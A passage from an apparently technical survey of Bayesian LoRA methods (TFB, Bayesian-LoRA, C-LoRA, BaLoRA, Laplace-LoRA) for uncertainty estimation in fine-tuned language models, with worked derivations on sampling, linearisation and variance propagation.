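The left side is the rise in loss, so any tolerance implies a value of λ. On a two-option task, the adapter gives its own answer a probability of at least 50%, so its loss on those answers is at most 0.69. A tolerance of 0.3% then allows a rise of at most 0.0021. A rank-8 adapter on two attention matrices in each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers has about 2.1 million entries in A, so λ is at most 2 × 10⁻⁹. Bayes' rule requires λ to be one over the number of training questions, which is about 0.0016 for the 640 questions of the small Winogrande set. TFB's λ matches the value for a training set of at least 500 million questions.

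Using the Bayesian value of λ would not fix this. The same formula would then allow the loss to rise by about 1,600 per question, far outside the range where the approximation holds. The KL term would outweigh the data and increase σ until the adapter stopped working. Millions of directions barely affect the training answers, so a realistic posterior would have a large variance in those directions and a small one in the few that matter, which a single σ cannot represent. TFB gets useful results because its tolerance keeps σ small enough for the sensitive directions, but the tolerance is a practical setting that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. Shi and colleagues suggest that adjusting it to each adapter could improve the results.

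They recommend trying TFB first on an existing adapter, with Bayesian methods that need more compute as a fallback. This advice is reasonable and does not depend on the theorem.

### Bayesian-LoRA: a small matrix that controls a large one

*Bayesian-LoRA* allows a more complicated posterior than BLoB while keeping the number of random quantities small. It borrows its structure from Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions in which the values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. Calculations with many points are expensive, so a sparse Gaussian process summarises the function by its values at a few inducing points. Bayesian-LoRA summarises a large weight matrix in a similar way with a small inducing matrix U:

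A | U ~ N(T_r U T_c, λ²Σ)

The trained matrices T_r and T_c expand U to the size of A. B has its own inducing matrix and projections. In the question-answering experiments the rank is 9 and each U is 9 × 9, so 81 random numbers control the average of a matrix A with 36,864 entries. The term λ²Σ adds noise around that average. The trained projections and additional noise parameters determine Σ, and λ is a learned number (not the λ of the previous section).

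Training maximises a variational objective with three parts: the expected log-likelihood, the KL divergence for the inducing matrices, and a penalty for the additional noise. With D entries in all the A and B matrices together, the penalty is

(D/2) · (λ² − 1 − 2 ln λ)

The penalty is zero at λ = 1 and grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Ordinary LoRA corresponds to λ = 0 and inducing matrices with zero variance, so it is a limiting case of the model, and the penalty keeps growing as training approaches it.

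The expression T_r U T_c resembles BA with an extra matrix in the middle. *Bayesian-LoRA* calls this a structural isomorphism between LoRA and sparse Gaussian processes, but states that the two are not algebraically equivalent. Any product of three matrices has this form, including ScalaBL's B diag(s) A, so the resemblance suggests a way to build the posterior but does not show that LoRA is a Gaussian process. The implementation applies the formula to A and B separately rather than to their product.

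A normalizing flow makes the distribution of U more flexible. It passes a random Gaussian matrix through a trained invertible function, which can produce skewed or correlated values. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the result, so the KL term can be estimated from samples. On OpenBookQA, one flow layer raised accuracy from 79.0% to 81.6% and lowered the NLL from 0.58 to 0.49, while the ECE barely changed, from 5.8% to 5.7%. Using four layers instead of one lowered the ECE to 4.9% but also reduced accuracy to 80.9%. Larger inducing matrices also improved calibration, but going beyond 16 × 16 helped little.

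With Llama 2 7B and four weight samples, Bayesian-LoRA had the highest accuracy on five of the six tasks. Its calibration was mixed compared with BLoB's.

| Task | ECE: BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA | NLL: BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 9.4 | 4.9 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.6 | 9.2 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ARC-Easy | 3.6 | 5.3 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Winogrande, medium | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
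| OpenBookQA | 3.8 | 5.7 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| BoolQ | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

On average, the two methods have nearly the same ECE, and BLoB has a slightly lower NLL. On the small Winogrande set, an ECE of 4.9% suggests good calibration, but an NLL of 0.79 is worse than the 0.69 from giving each of the two options a 50% probability. A few wrong answers with extreme confidence could explain this combination, as could an NLL that counts the probability the model gives to tokens other than the two answers.

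Differences in training may also confound the comparison. Bayesian-LoRA trains with label smoothing, which makes the model aim for a probability of about 90% for the correct answer instead of 100%, and it stops training at the checkpoint with the lowest validation NLL. Both measures reduce overconfidence even without a posterior. *Bayesian-LoRA* states that all methods share the same settings, but its BLoB figures for all six tasks match those Wang and colleagues had already published. The figures probably come from the earlier runs, in which case the two methods were trained differently. The flow ablation avoids this problem because its versions differ only in flow depth.

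The experiments on larger models, with 14 and 30 billion weights, used only mathematics problems, where Bayesian-LoRA also improved calibration.

### Distributions without a Gaussian form

Another way to simplify the posterior is to make each LoRA component either present or absent. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, call their version DALorRA. It has the same structure as ScalaBL, but each of the eight factors is 1 with a learned probability and 0 otherwise:

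ΔW = B diag(z) A, with zⱼ equal to 0 or 1

The prior gives every component the same probability p₀ of being active, and training starts from that value. A KL term then penalises each learned probability for moving away from p₀. Since gradients cannot pass through a hard switch, training replaces each zⱼ with a smooth value between 0 and 1:

zⱼ = sigmoid((φⱼ + noise) / τ)

Here φⱼ determines the learned probability, and a small τ pushes the switch values close to 0 or 1. At test time, the model averages its predictions over ten sets of switches that are exactly 0 or 1. At rank 8, each matrix has only 256 possible sets, but a model with many adapted matrices has a vast number of combinations.

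These switches resemble dropout applied to whole components, except that the data determine how often each component is off. Zhang and colleagues report that this works better than a fixed dropout rate. If a component's probability of being on approaches zero, training has effectively removed it and lowered the rank.

But the learned probability also fixes the amount of uncertainty. A component that is active 90% of the time has an average strength of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Because this component disappears in one sample out of ten, the model cannot use it to represent one that is certainly needed but whose strength is uncertain by 30%. ScalaBL can represent this case, but it cannot give a component a substantial chance of being exactly zero. As in ScalaBL, A and B have no uncertainty of their own.

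Sampling methods don't assume a form for the posterior. Langevin sampling repeatedly moves the weights a small step towards higher posterior density and adds random noise. With suitable step sizes, the weights it visits over a long run approximate draws from the posterior, including its correlations and curved regions. The method stores no variances, but it must keep a full copy of the adapter for each weight sample that will be used later. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (October 2026) applies this approach to LoRA and describes Laplace-LoRA, ScalaBL and TFB as existing alternatives. It also notes that running Langevin steps during fine-tuning does not by itself make a method Bayesian in this sense. An earlier method, BayesTune, uses them to choose which parameters to train, so the weights it visits are not posterior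 samples of the final adapter.

### Noise that depends on the question

A new question without an answer adds no information about the adapter weights, so the posterior p(θ | D) is the same for every question. C-LoRA and BaLoRA instead make the amount of noise in the weights depend on the question.

Rahmati and colleagues argue that a fixed distribution over weights neglects how the input affects uncertainty. This is only partly true, because even fixed weight noise has a different effect on different inputs. C-LoRA nevertheless gives the model more freedom. It places an 8 × 8 matrix E between B and A and draws a new E for each input. In each adapted layer, it works as follows:

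1. A reduces the layer's input x to eight numbers, z = Ax.
2. A small neural network takes z and returns 64 means and 64 standard deviations.
3. The model draws E from the corresponding Gaussian.
4. The layer outputs W₀x + BEz.

With 64 hidden units, the small network has about 8,900 weights per adapted matrix at rank 8. The draws in early layers change the inputs to later ones, so the distribution of E in each layer depends on the noise in earlier layers.

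The training objective shows how this differs from a posterior over weights. BLoB balances the log-likelihood of n questions against a single KL term. C-LoRA has a separate random matrix for every question and therefore n KL terms:

Σᵢ ( E[log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, Eᵢ)] − KL[q(Eᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ p(Eᵢ)] )

In the earlier example with one weight, the posterior standard deviation fell from 0.57 with ten questions to 0.24 with a hundred. If every question had its own weight with the same prior, each question would add at most 0.25 to its weight's prior precision of 1, so each weight's posterior standard deviation would stay between 0.89 and 1, however many questions there were.

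C-LoRA's noise need not shrink with more data, so it does not represent epistemic uncertainty. Rahmati and colleagues say they model only aleatoric uncertainty, meaning randomness in the answers themselves. They suggest adding a distribution over A, B or the small network's weights to capture epistemic uncertainty, but they don't test this in their experiments.

The table shows their results on Llama 2 7B, averaged over the six tasks. "Fixed Gaussian on E" omits the small network, so it uses the same distribution for every question.

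| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP adapter | 77.7 | 19.7 | 1.62 |
| BLoB, mean network | 78.2 | 13.1 | 0.73 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 76.5 | 6.0 | 0.56 |
| Fixed Gaussian on E, mean network | 76.3 | 15.3 | 0.88 |
| Fixed Gaussian on E, ten samples | 76.1 | 11.5 | 0.73 |
| C-LoRA, mean network | 76.7 | 6.3 | 0.57 |
| C-LoRA, ten samples | 75.3 | 4.9 | 0.58 |

The fixed Gaussian on E has 64 standard deviations per matrix, eight times as many as ScalaBL, but it performed much worse than BLoB. ScalaBL came close to BLoB in its own tests. The number of standard deviations therefore does not determine how well a method works. Training details such as the weight of the KL term may matter more.

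C-LoRA's mean network, which makes one prediction without noise, achieves almost all of the improvement. Drawing ten samples lowered the average ECE by another 1.4 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and did not improve the NLL. Temperature scaling the mean network reduced ECE more than sampling did, to an average of 4.0% compared with 4.9% for ten samples. Adding temperature scaling to the ten samples hardly changed the average ECE and made calibration worse on OpenBookQA and BoolQ, probably because sampling had already lowered the confidence enough.

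Part of C-LoRA's advantage over the MAP adapter and BLoB may come from shorter training. Rahmati and colleagues trained C-LoRA for 1,500 steps on most tasks and the baselines for 5,000. Wang and colleagues removed most of the ordinary adapter's excess NLL on the small Winogrande set just by shortening training. Running BLoB for 1,500 steps would show how much of the difference comes from the small network.

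### BaLoRA: noise in proportion to the weights

Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, make the noise in each entry of A proportional to the entry itself:

Aᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ + √α(x) · |Mᵢⱼ| · εᵢⱼ

Here M holds the trained values, ε is standard normal noise, and a small network computes the noise scale α(x) from the layer's input. With α = 0.04, every entry has a standard deviation of 20% of its size, so large weights get more noise than small ones and a weight of zero gets none. The reverse is common in Gaussian posteriors, where a weight that the data do not constrain stays near zero and has a large variance.

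The prior is also unusual. It gives each entry a mean of zero and a variance of p/(1 − p) times Mᵢⱼ², where p plays the role of a dropout rate. Because the prior and the noise both scale with M, the trained values cancel out of the KL divergence, leaving for each weight

KL = ½ · [ (α + 1)(1 − p)/p + ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln α − 1 ]

(*BaLoRA* prints the first (1 − p) as (1 + p), which does not follow from its prior.) The divergence is smallest when α equals p/(1 − p), so at p = 0.1 it pulls the noise towards 33% of each weight's size. It does not penalise the size of the weights, so the prior does not favour small changes to the pretrained model. The prior changes with the weights during training, and in that respect BaLoRA is closer to dropout with a learned, input-dependent rate than to Bayesian inference with a fixed prior.

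Coscia and colleagues report that BaLoRA improves accuracy, which other Bayesian adapters generally do not. Across eight commonsense tasks with Llama 3 8B, BaLoRA averaged 84.7% and LoRA 80.8%. They describe this as a controlled comparison under identical settings, but elsewhere they credit the same LoRA figures to an earlier paper, so small differences in setup may have affected the result. With its best settings, BaLoRA averaged 86.7%, the same as HiRA, a non-Bayesian variant of LoRA, although BaLoRA scored higher on six of the eight tasks.

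The language experiments measure only accuracy, so the evidence on calibration comes from image classification, where BaLoRA and LoRA differed little. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 4.1% for BaLoRA and 4.3% for LoRA, and on three other datasets the two methods differed by at most 0.1 points.

Coscia and colleagues also tested whether individual predictions with higher uncertainty had larger errors. They trained adapters to predict the band gap of porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks, a property related to how well a material conducts electricity. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering, was 0.35 for BaLoRA and 0.31 for an ensemble of LoRA adapters. BaLoRA needed only one fine-tuning run, while the ensemble needed several. But at a correlation of 0.35, many predictions with low predicted uncertainty still have large errors.

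## How do sampling and linearisation turn weight variance into output variance?

Sampling and linearisation are the two main ways to turn a distribution over adapter weights into a distribution over answers. Sampling runs the model with many adapters drawn from that distribution and averages the predictions. Linearisation replaces the model with a first-order approximation and computes the variance of its logits with a formula. BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB use sampling, and Laplace-LoRA uses linearisation.

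### Averaging over sampled adapters

Sampling draws N adapters from the posterior, runs the model once with each for every question, and averages the resulting probabilities, not the logits. In the earlier example, three adapters gave an answer probabilities of 99%, 70% and 35%, which average 68%. Averaging the logits first would give 83%, because the logit for 99% is extreme and dominates the mean. Wang and colleagues averaged logits for their deep-ensemble baseline, which may partly explain why three adapters lowered the ECE on the small Winogrande set only from 29.8% to 28.5%.

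Averaging the samples' probabilities also never gives a higher NLL than the mean NLL of the individual samples, because −ln is convex. If the answer in the example is correct, the three adapters have a mean NLL of 0.47, while their average prediction has an NLL of 0.39. The average prediction can still have a higher NLL than the mean network, because the mean network can do better than a typical sample.

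### What ten samples leave unresolved

If the probability of an answer varies between adapters with standard deviation s, its average over N independently sampled adapters has a standard error of s/√N. With s = 0.3, the standard error is 0.095 for ten samples and 0.03 for a hundred. Each further digit of precision therefore takes a hundred times as many passes through the model.

An error of 0.095 can change the predicted answer. Suppose an option's true average probability on a two-option question is 55%. With s = 0.3, the average of ten samples falls below 50% about 30% of the time, and the average of a hundred samples does so about 5% of the time. Such errors may be one reason BLoB's accuracy on the small Winogrande set was lower with five samples than with ten.

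Ten samples can also miss a less probable answer. If adapters that give a different answer make up 5% of the posterior, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten samples is one of them.

Random errors in accuracy largely cancel over a test set with thousands of questions, but the NLL remains biased upward because underestimating the average probability of a correct answer raises the NLL by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. For a correct answer with true average probability p, the expected excess is roughly s²/(2Np²). With N = 10, this is 0.01 for p = 0.6 and s = 0.3, but 0.2 for p = 0.1 and s = 0.2. Most of the excess therefore comes from questions where the model gives the correct answer a low probability.

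On ARC-Challenge, BLoB's NLL fell from 0.90 with five samples to 0.78 with ten. If the excess from using only N samples shrank in proportion to 1/N, the NLL would approach about 0.66 as N grew. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, but it suggests that ten samples understate how well the posterior predicts. Wang and colleagues chose ten as a compromise between precision and computation.

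### Linearisation and the variance of the logits

Linearisation starts from the trained weights θ̂ and approximates the logits f for a question x by a straight line in the weights:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + J(θ − θ̂)

The matrix J holds the derivative of each logit with respect to each adapter weight. With four answer options and 6 million weights, it has four rows and 6 million columns. The approximation is linear in the weights but not in the question, so J must be recomputed for each question x.

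The distribution of the logits follows in three steps. Under the posterior N(θ̂, Σ), the deviation δ = θ − θ̂ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. Each entry of Jδ is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian numbers, so Jδ is Gaussian too, also with mean zero. Its covariance is

Λ = E[(Jδ)(Jδ)ᵀ] = J E[δδᵀ] Jᵀ = JΣJᵀ

The logits are therefore Gaussian, with the trained network's logits as their mean and Λ as their covariance. With four options, Λ is only a 4 × 4 matrix.

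Suppose only two weights affect a logit, and they are independent under the posterior, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. If J = (2, 10), each weight contributes a variance of 1 to the logit, for a total of 2. The second weight contributes as much as the first, despite its smaller standard deviation, because the logit is more sensitive to it. If the two weights instead had a correlation of −1, their effects would cancel and the logit would have no variance. The correlations in Σ can therefore matter as much as the variances.

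To obtain probabilities, Yang and colleagues find a matrix L with LLᵀ = Λ and draw logits as

z = f(x, θ̂) + Lξ

where ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. They apply softmax to each draw and average the results. These draws don't require the model to run again, so a program can take thousands of them and make the sampling error negligible. The main expense is computing J.

### Why sampling from a Laplace posterior can do damage

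Linearising the network often improves predictions from a Laplace posterior, even though it adds a second approximation to the Gaussian one. One reason follows from the algebra of LoRA.

As explained earlier, the adapters (B, A) and (BR, R⁻¹A) give the same model for every invertible matrix R. Take R = I + εS, where S is any r × r matrix and ε is small. To first order, moving to the equivalent adapter changes the factors by

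δB = εBS and δA = −εSA

A Gaussian posterior extends along this straight line, so consider what happens to the product there:

(B + δB)(A + δA) = BA + (δB·A + B·δA) + δB·δA

The terms in brackets are εBSA − εBSA = 0. The last term is −ε²BS²A, which is generally not zero. The linearised model contains only the first-order terms, so its logits stay exactly the same for every question, while the real model changes at second order. If S is the identity, the sampled update is (1 − ε²)BA, so the adapter weakens. If S generates a rotation with S² = −I, the update is (1 + ε²)BA and the adapter becomes too strong, because a step along the tangent to a circle ends outside the circle.

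A full Laplace approximation keeps the entire prior variance in these directions because the training data do not constrain them. But for large matrices, the symmetry alone probably does little harm. If the 65,536 entries of A and B have a typical size of 0.02 and the prior standard deviation σ is 0.1, a typical step in the scaling direction has ε of about 0.02 and weakens the adapter by only 0.04%.

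The many other directions that the data do not constrain matter more. If nearly every entry of δA and δB has the prior's standard deviation, each entry of δB·δA has a standard deviation of σ²√r. With σ = 0.1 and r = 8, this is 0.028, which exceeds the typical pretrained weight size of 0.02 assumed earlier. With σ = 0.01, it is 0.0003. Sampling from a wide posterior can therefore add noise larger than the pretrained weights, while linearised prediction omits the δB·δA term.

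The estimate assumes a posterior with the full curvature matrix. Laplace-LoRA instead treats A and B as separate blocks, which wrongly constrains some moves along the symmetry. These moves still do not change the linearised logits, but the estimated variance in other directions may be wrong. Roy and colleagues note more generally that diagonal and block-diagonal approximations break the invariance their theory relies on.

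### Does the explanation agree with experiments?

Two papers compared sampling and linearisation directly. Both used image classifiers and other small networks without adapters, but their results agree with this derivation. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, compared the two using the same type of Laplace posterior. On the ten-class image set CIFAR10, the trained network was 80.9% accurate. Linearised prediction reached 81.4%, but averaging the predictions of sampled networks gave 21.7%. The NLL of the sampled networks was 2.11, close to the 2.30 from guessing uniformly.

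Immer and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the model used to compute the posterior and the model used to make predictions. The usual curvature formula for a Laplace approximation, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, drops the network's second derivatives. This is exact for a linearised network, so the resulting Gaussian is the posterior of that network. They conclude that predictions should use the linearised network too.

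Their simplest example has one input x and the logit 5·tanh(wx + b). In the data, the class switches from one to the other as x increases, so the slope w should be positive. The true posterior is skewed and has almost no mass at negative slopes, but the symmetric Gaussian extends into them. Suppose the trained values are w = 2 and b = 0, and a sample has w = −1. At x = 1, the original function then gives the correct class a probability of 2%, since the step now runs the wrong way. The linearised function gives 98%, because tanh is nearly flat at the trained value and its linear approximation there changes little as w moves.

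Roy and colleagues attribute the failure to directions that leave the training predictions unchanged, which include symmetries like LoRA's. On MNIST's handwritten digits, their sampled networks were 14.6% accurate, while the linearised version was 92.6% accurate. They then replaced the Gaussian with a random walk of many small steps, recalculating the curvature along the way. Samples from this walk were 98.7% accurate without linearisation. The low accuracy therefore comes from the shape of the Gaussian, and sampling works well when the posterior follows the curved sets of equivalent solutions.

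Sampling also works better with a narrower Gaussian. Immer and colleagues tested an earlier method that artificially concentrates the Laplace posterior. On CIFAR10, sampling from this posterior gave 80.8% accuracy and an NLL of 0.59, slightly better than the 0.60 from linearised prediction. But Roy and colleagues warn that a strong enough prior can shrink the predictive uncertainty almost to zero.

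Even with linearisation, some posteriors give worse predictions than the single trained network. On a small digit-recognition dataset, Immer and colleagues measured an NLL of 0.09 for the trained network, 0.25 for linearised prediction and 0.88 for sampling. Linearisation avoided most of the increase in NLL that sampling caused.

These findings are not evidence against sampling in BLoB, ScalaBL or TFB. All three keep B fixed, so each layer's weight matrix is linear in the random numbers and the term δB·δA never appears. BLoB and ScalaBL also run the real model with sampled weights during training, which penalises noise that damages its answers, and TFB checks the noise on the real model before accepting it. Immer and colleagues' consistency argument therefore supports using the real model for these methods and the linearised model for Laplace-LoRA.

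### From logit variance to probabilities

On a question with two options, only the difference between their logits matters. If this difference is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the predicted probability is the average of the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−d) over that Gaussian. The integral has no exact formula, but the sigmoid closely resembles the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian, known as the probit function. Matching the slopes of the two curves at zero gives

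p ≈ sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

For m = 2 and v = 4, the square root is 1.60 and the probability is 0.78. With no variance it would be 0.88. Numerical integration gives 0.775, so the approximation is accurate here.

Variance in the logit difference lowers the average probability because the sigmoid flattens at high values. Increasing the difference from 2 to 4 raises the probability from 88% to 98%, but decreasing it from 2 to 0 lowers the probability to 50%.

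The formula has the same form as temperature scaling, with √(1 + πv/8) as the temperature. Ordinary temperature scaling uses one temperature for all questions, but here the temperature for each question depends on how strongly the uncertain weights affect its logits. Linearised prediction can therefore lower confidence more on some questions than on others. How useful this is depends on whether v is larger on the questions the model gets wrong.

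With two options, the averaged probability stays on the same side of 50% as the trained network's, so linearised prediction can change the chosen answer only through sampling error. Laplace-LoRA's accuracy on the medium Winogrande set was 73.4% both before and after the Laplace step. With more options, the logit differences can have unequal variances, which can change the ranking of the options. On ARC-Challenge, which has four options, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 65.3%.

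### Why covariances between logits matter

The variance of a logit difference depends on the covariance of the two logits:

v = Λ₁₁ + Λ₂₂ − 2Λ₁₂

Suppose two logits each have a variance of 4 and their covariance is 3.9. Their difference then has a variance of 4 + 4 − 7.8 = 0.2. Ignoring the covariance would give 8, which is 40 times the correct value. Such strong correlations are plausible because the logits come from the same layers. A change in the adapter that raises the logits of all the answer letters equally adds to each logit's variance but doesn't change the softmax probabilities over those letters.

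Yang and colleagues compared four ways of turning the Gaussian logits into probabilities:

- **Joint sampling** draws logits using the whole matrix Λ.
- **Independent sampling** uses only the variances on its diagonal.
- **The generalised probit formula** divides each logit by √(1 + πΛᵢᵢ/8) and then applies softmax.
- **The Laplace bridge** converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one.

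For C options with mean logits μ, the Laplace bridge sets the Dirichlet parameters to

αᵢ = (1/Λᵢᵢ) · (1 − 2/C + (e^μᵢ / C²) Σⱼ e^−μⱼ)

and the predicted probability of option i is αᵢ divided by the sum of all the α's. The table applies the four methods to a two-option question with a mean logit difference of 2 and a variance of 4 for each logit.

| Method | Covariance 3.9 | Covariance 0 |
|---|---|---|
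| Joint sampling, many draws | 87% | 73% |
| Independent sampling, many draws | 73% | 73% |
| Generalised probit | 78% | 78% |
| Laplace bridge | 88% | 88% |

Only joint sampling gives a prediction that depends on the covariance. The Laplace bridge prediction doesn't depend even on the variance here, because the factor 1/Λᵢᵢ cancels in the predicted probability when all the logits have the same variance. With two options, the result is exactly the trained network's 88%.

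The generalised probit formula has a different flaw. Adding the same number to every logit should not change the probabilities, but here it can, because the formula divides each logit by a factor that depends on that logit's own variance. If two logits are 2 and 0, with variances of 4 and 0, the formula gives the first option a probability of 78%. Adding 10 to both logits lowers that to 7%. Applying the two-option formula to the difference between the logits, with the correct variance for that difference, avoids this problem.

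Yang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 2 7B with the six question-answering tasks. Joint sampling consistently had the highest accuracy and was among the best methods on NLL. The Laplace bridge was often the worst, while independent sampling and the probit formula sometimes did worse than joint sampling. Yang and colleagues suggest that the three weaker methods did worse because they ignore the covariances. This cannot fully explain the Laplace bridge's results, since the other two also ignore the covariances. The Laplace bridge may do worse than they do because equal variances cancel.

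### How much do the samples disagree?

Entropy can separate the two cases described earlier, in which an average of 50% comes either from undecided adapters or from confident ones that contradict each other. The entropy of a set of probabilities measures uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is 1 bit for an even split between two options and 0 for a certain answer. If p̄ is the average of the sampled probabilities p₁, …, p_N, its entropy splits into two parts:

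H(p̄) = (1/N) Σₙ H(pₙ) + I

The sum is the expected entropy, which is the average uncertainty in the individual adapters' predictions. The remainder I is the mutual information between the answer and the adapter weights, which is how much knowing the right adapter would reduce uncertainty about the answer. It is never negative, and it is zero when all the samples give the same probabilities.

If two weight samples give one of two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each sample alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Two samples of 0.5 have the same average, but each has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. More fine-tuning data could help settle the disagreement in the first pair, but the second pair gives no evidence that more data would help.

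This makes mutual information useful for deciding which examples to label. In the *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* benchmark, Samplawski and colleagues start with ten labelled examples. In each round they train an adapter from scratch, then label the ten unlabelled examples with the highest mutual information and add them to the training set. A single MLE adapter provides no weight samples to compare, so for such methods they use the total entropy instead, which is also high for questions that are ambiguous under any adapter.

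The same split applies to draws of linearised logits. For a two-option question with probability p and a small variance v of the logit difference, the mutual information is approximately p(1 − p)v/(2 ln 2) bits. With v = 0.2, it is 0.036 bits at p = 50% and 0.001 bits at p = 99%. The adapters can therefore disagree about the answer much more on one question than on another, even when the logit variance is the same.

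The mutual information in this formula also depends on the assumed posterior. Doubling every entry of Σ doubles v and so doubles the mutual information, even though the data have not changed. The choice of λ in Laplace-LoRA and the loss tolerance in TFB therefore help set the scale of the mutual information. When v is small, rescaling Σ does not change how questions rank by mutual information, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the number of bits.

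Using too few samples biases the mutual information estimate downwards. When the spread is small, the estimate is about 10% too low on average with ten samples and about half the true value with two. C-LoRA's noise need not shrink with more data, so a high value still indicates disagreement between samples but doesn't mean that more data would help.

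## Can variance be carried through a transformer layer by layer?

Variance propagation uses formulas to compute the mean and variance of every activation in a single forward pass. It avoids the repeated passes of sampling and the gradients that linearisation needs. The calculation is exact for a single LoRA layer with a fixed B. Every later step needs an approximation, and the errors can accumulate over dozens of layers.

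### One LoRA layer

A LoRA layer computes h = W₀x + BAx. If x is known and only A is random, all the noise comes from Ax, which has just r entries. In the three methods below, these entries are independent Gaussians, so the output is Gaussian with covariance B diag(v) Bᵀ, where v holds the entries' variances.

BLoB gives each entry of A its own standard deviation Ωₖⱼ. Entry k of Ax is the sum of Aₖⱼxⱼ over j, so

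Cov(h) = B diag( Σⱼ Ωₖⱼ² xⱼ² ) Bᵀ

ScalaBL instead multiplies entry k of Ax by a random factor with standard deviation sₖ, which gives

Cov(h) = B diag( sₖ² (Ax)ₖ² ) Bᵀ

TFB's noise in the full weight matrix is equally large in every direction that B can reach, which gives

Cov(h) = σ²‖x‖² UUᵀ

The columns of U are r perpendicular directions, and the variance is σ²‖x‖² in each of them.

Suppose a rank-1 adapter has input x = (1, 2) and B = (2, −1)ᵀ, and the entries of A have means M = (0.5, −0.25) and standard deviations Ω = (0.1, 0.2). The mean of Ax is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Under BLoB, its variance is 0.1² · 1² + 0.2² · 2² = 0.17. B multiplies this random number by 2 and by −1, so the outputs have variances of 0.68 and 0.17 and a correlation of −1. ScalaBL, with M as its fixed matrix A, gives both outputs zero variance because it only rescales Ax, which is zero here. TFB gives variances of 4σ²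 and σ².

BaLoRA's noise is proportional to each entry of A, so this input has variances of 2α and 0.5α, where α is the noise scale. Coscia and colleagues state that inputs which A maps to zero have no uncertainty. Their covariance formula contradicts this, although the statement is true of ScalaBL.

The difference matters for unfamiliar inputs. If the fine-tuning data never contained a feature, nothing in training pushed A to respond to it. ScalaBL may then add almost no noise, so the layer returns the pretrained model's output with no sign that the adapter lacks evidence about this input. BLoB can do better in principle. When xⱼ is always close to zero in training, the data barely constrain Aₖⱼ, and the KL term pushes Ωₖⱼ up towards the prior. A new question with a large xⱼ would get a large variance. In practice, Ω starts far below the prior and may not have time to grow that much.

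TFB's noise depends only on the length of x. Llama models normalise the input just before the query and value matrices, which fixes its length apart from the effect of a learned scale for each entry. TFB therefore adds a similar amount of noise for familiar and unfamiliar tokens, so differences in the final uncertainty must come mostly from how later layers amplify or dampen that noise.

Sampling the output of one layer takes little compute. Coscia and colleagues draw r random numbers, scale them and multiply by B, which gives an exact sample without forming the covariance matrix. At rank 8, this takes eight random numbers per token and avoids forming a 4096 by 4096 matrix. But the same matrix A processes every token in a question, so the noise at different tokens is correlated. For two tokens with inputs x and x′, the covariance between their outputs under BLoB is B diag(Σⱼ Ωₖⱼ² xⱼx′ⱼ) Bᵀ.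 Drawing the eight numbers independently for each token would lose this correlation.

### When B is random too

Some methods, including IVON, also make B random. Suppose an entry of Ax has mean m and variance v, and the entry of B that multiplies it has mean μ and variance ω. If the two are independent, their product has variance

(μ² + ω)(m² + v) − μ²m² = μ²v + ωm² + ωv

The variance of a single output is the sum of the variances contributed by the r components, provided the components are independent. The output is no longer exactly Gaussian, because a product of two Gaussians has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

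Doyle and colleagues use this calculation to add noise during training, but their formula omits the last term, ωv. In their posterior, the variance of every weight in a component is α times its squared mean, so the missing term is α times the first one. The omission hardly matters at α = 0.01, but at α = 1 the missing term is as large as the first. Their method removes components once ln α exceeds 4 (α above about 55), so components near that threshold receive far too little noise.

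They also draw the noise for each output independently, which ignores the correlations. In the rank-1 example, if a later layer adds the first output to twice the second, the noise cancels exactly, since 2 − 2 = 0. Independent draws with the same variances would give that sum a variance of 0.68 + 4 · 0.17 = 1.36.

### Rules for the rest of the network

After the first random layer, the inputs to later layers are also random. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson et al., 2024) derived rules for carrying variance through a whole transformer, and *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade et al., 2026) replaced several of them. In their simplest form, the rules keep one mean μ and one variance v for each activation and ignore correlations.

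**Linear layers.** The mean passes through the mean weights. For a BLoB layer, the general rule gives output i the variance

Σⱼ (W₀ + BM)ᵢⱼ² vⱼ + Σₖ Bᵢₖ² Σⱼ Ωₖⱼ² (μⱼ² + vⱼ)

The first term carries forward noise from earlier layers, and the second adds the noise of this layer's adapter. The rule requires the weights to be independent of their inputs, which holds for BLoB because the inputs depend only on the weights of earlier layers. It also requires the inputs to be uncorrelated, which fails as soon as one adapted layer feeds into the next. The rule can then overestimate or underestimate the variance. In the rank-1 example, it gives a variance of 1.36 for both the first output plus twice the second, where the correct value is 0, and the first output minus twice the second, where the correct value is 2.72.

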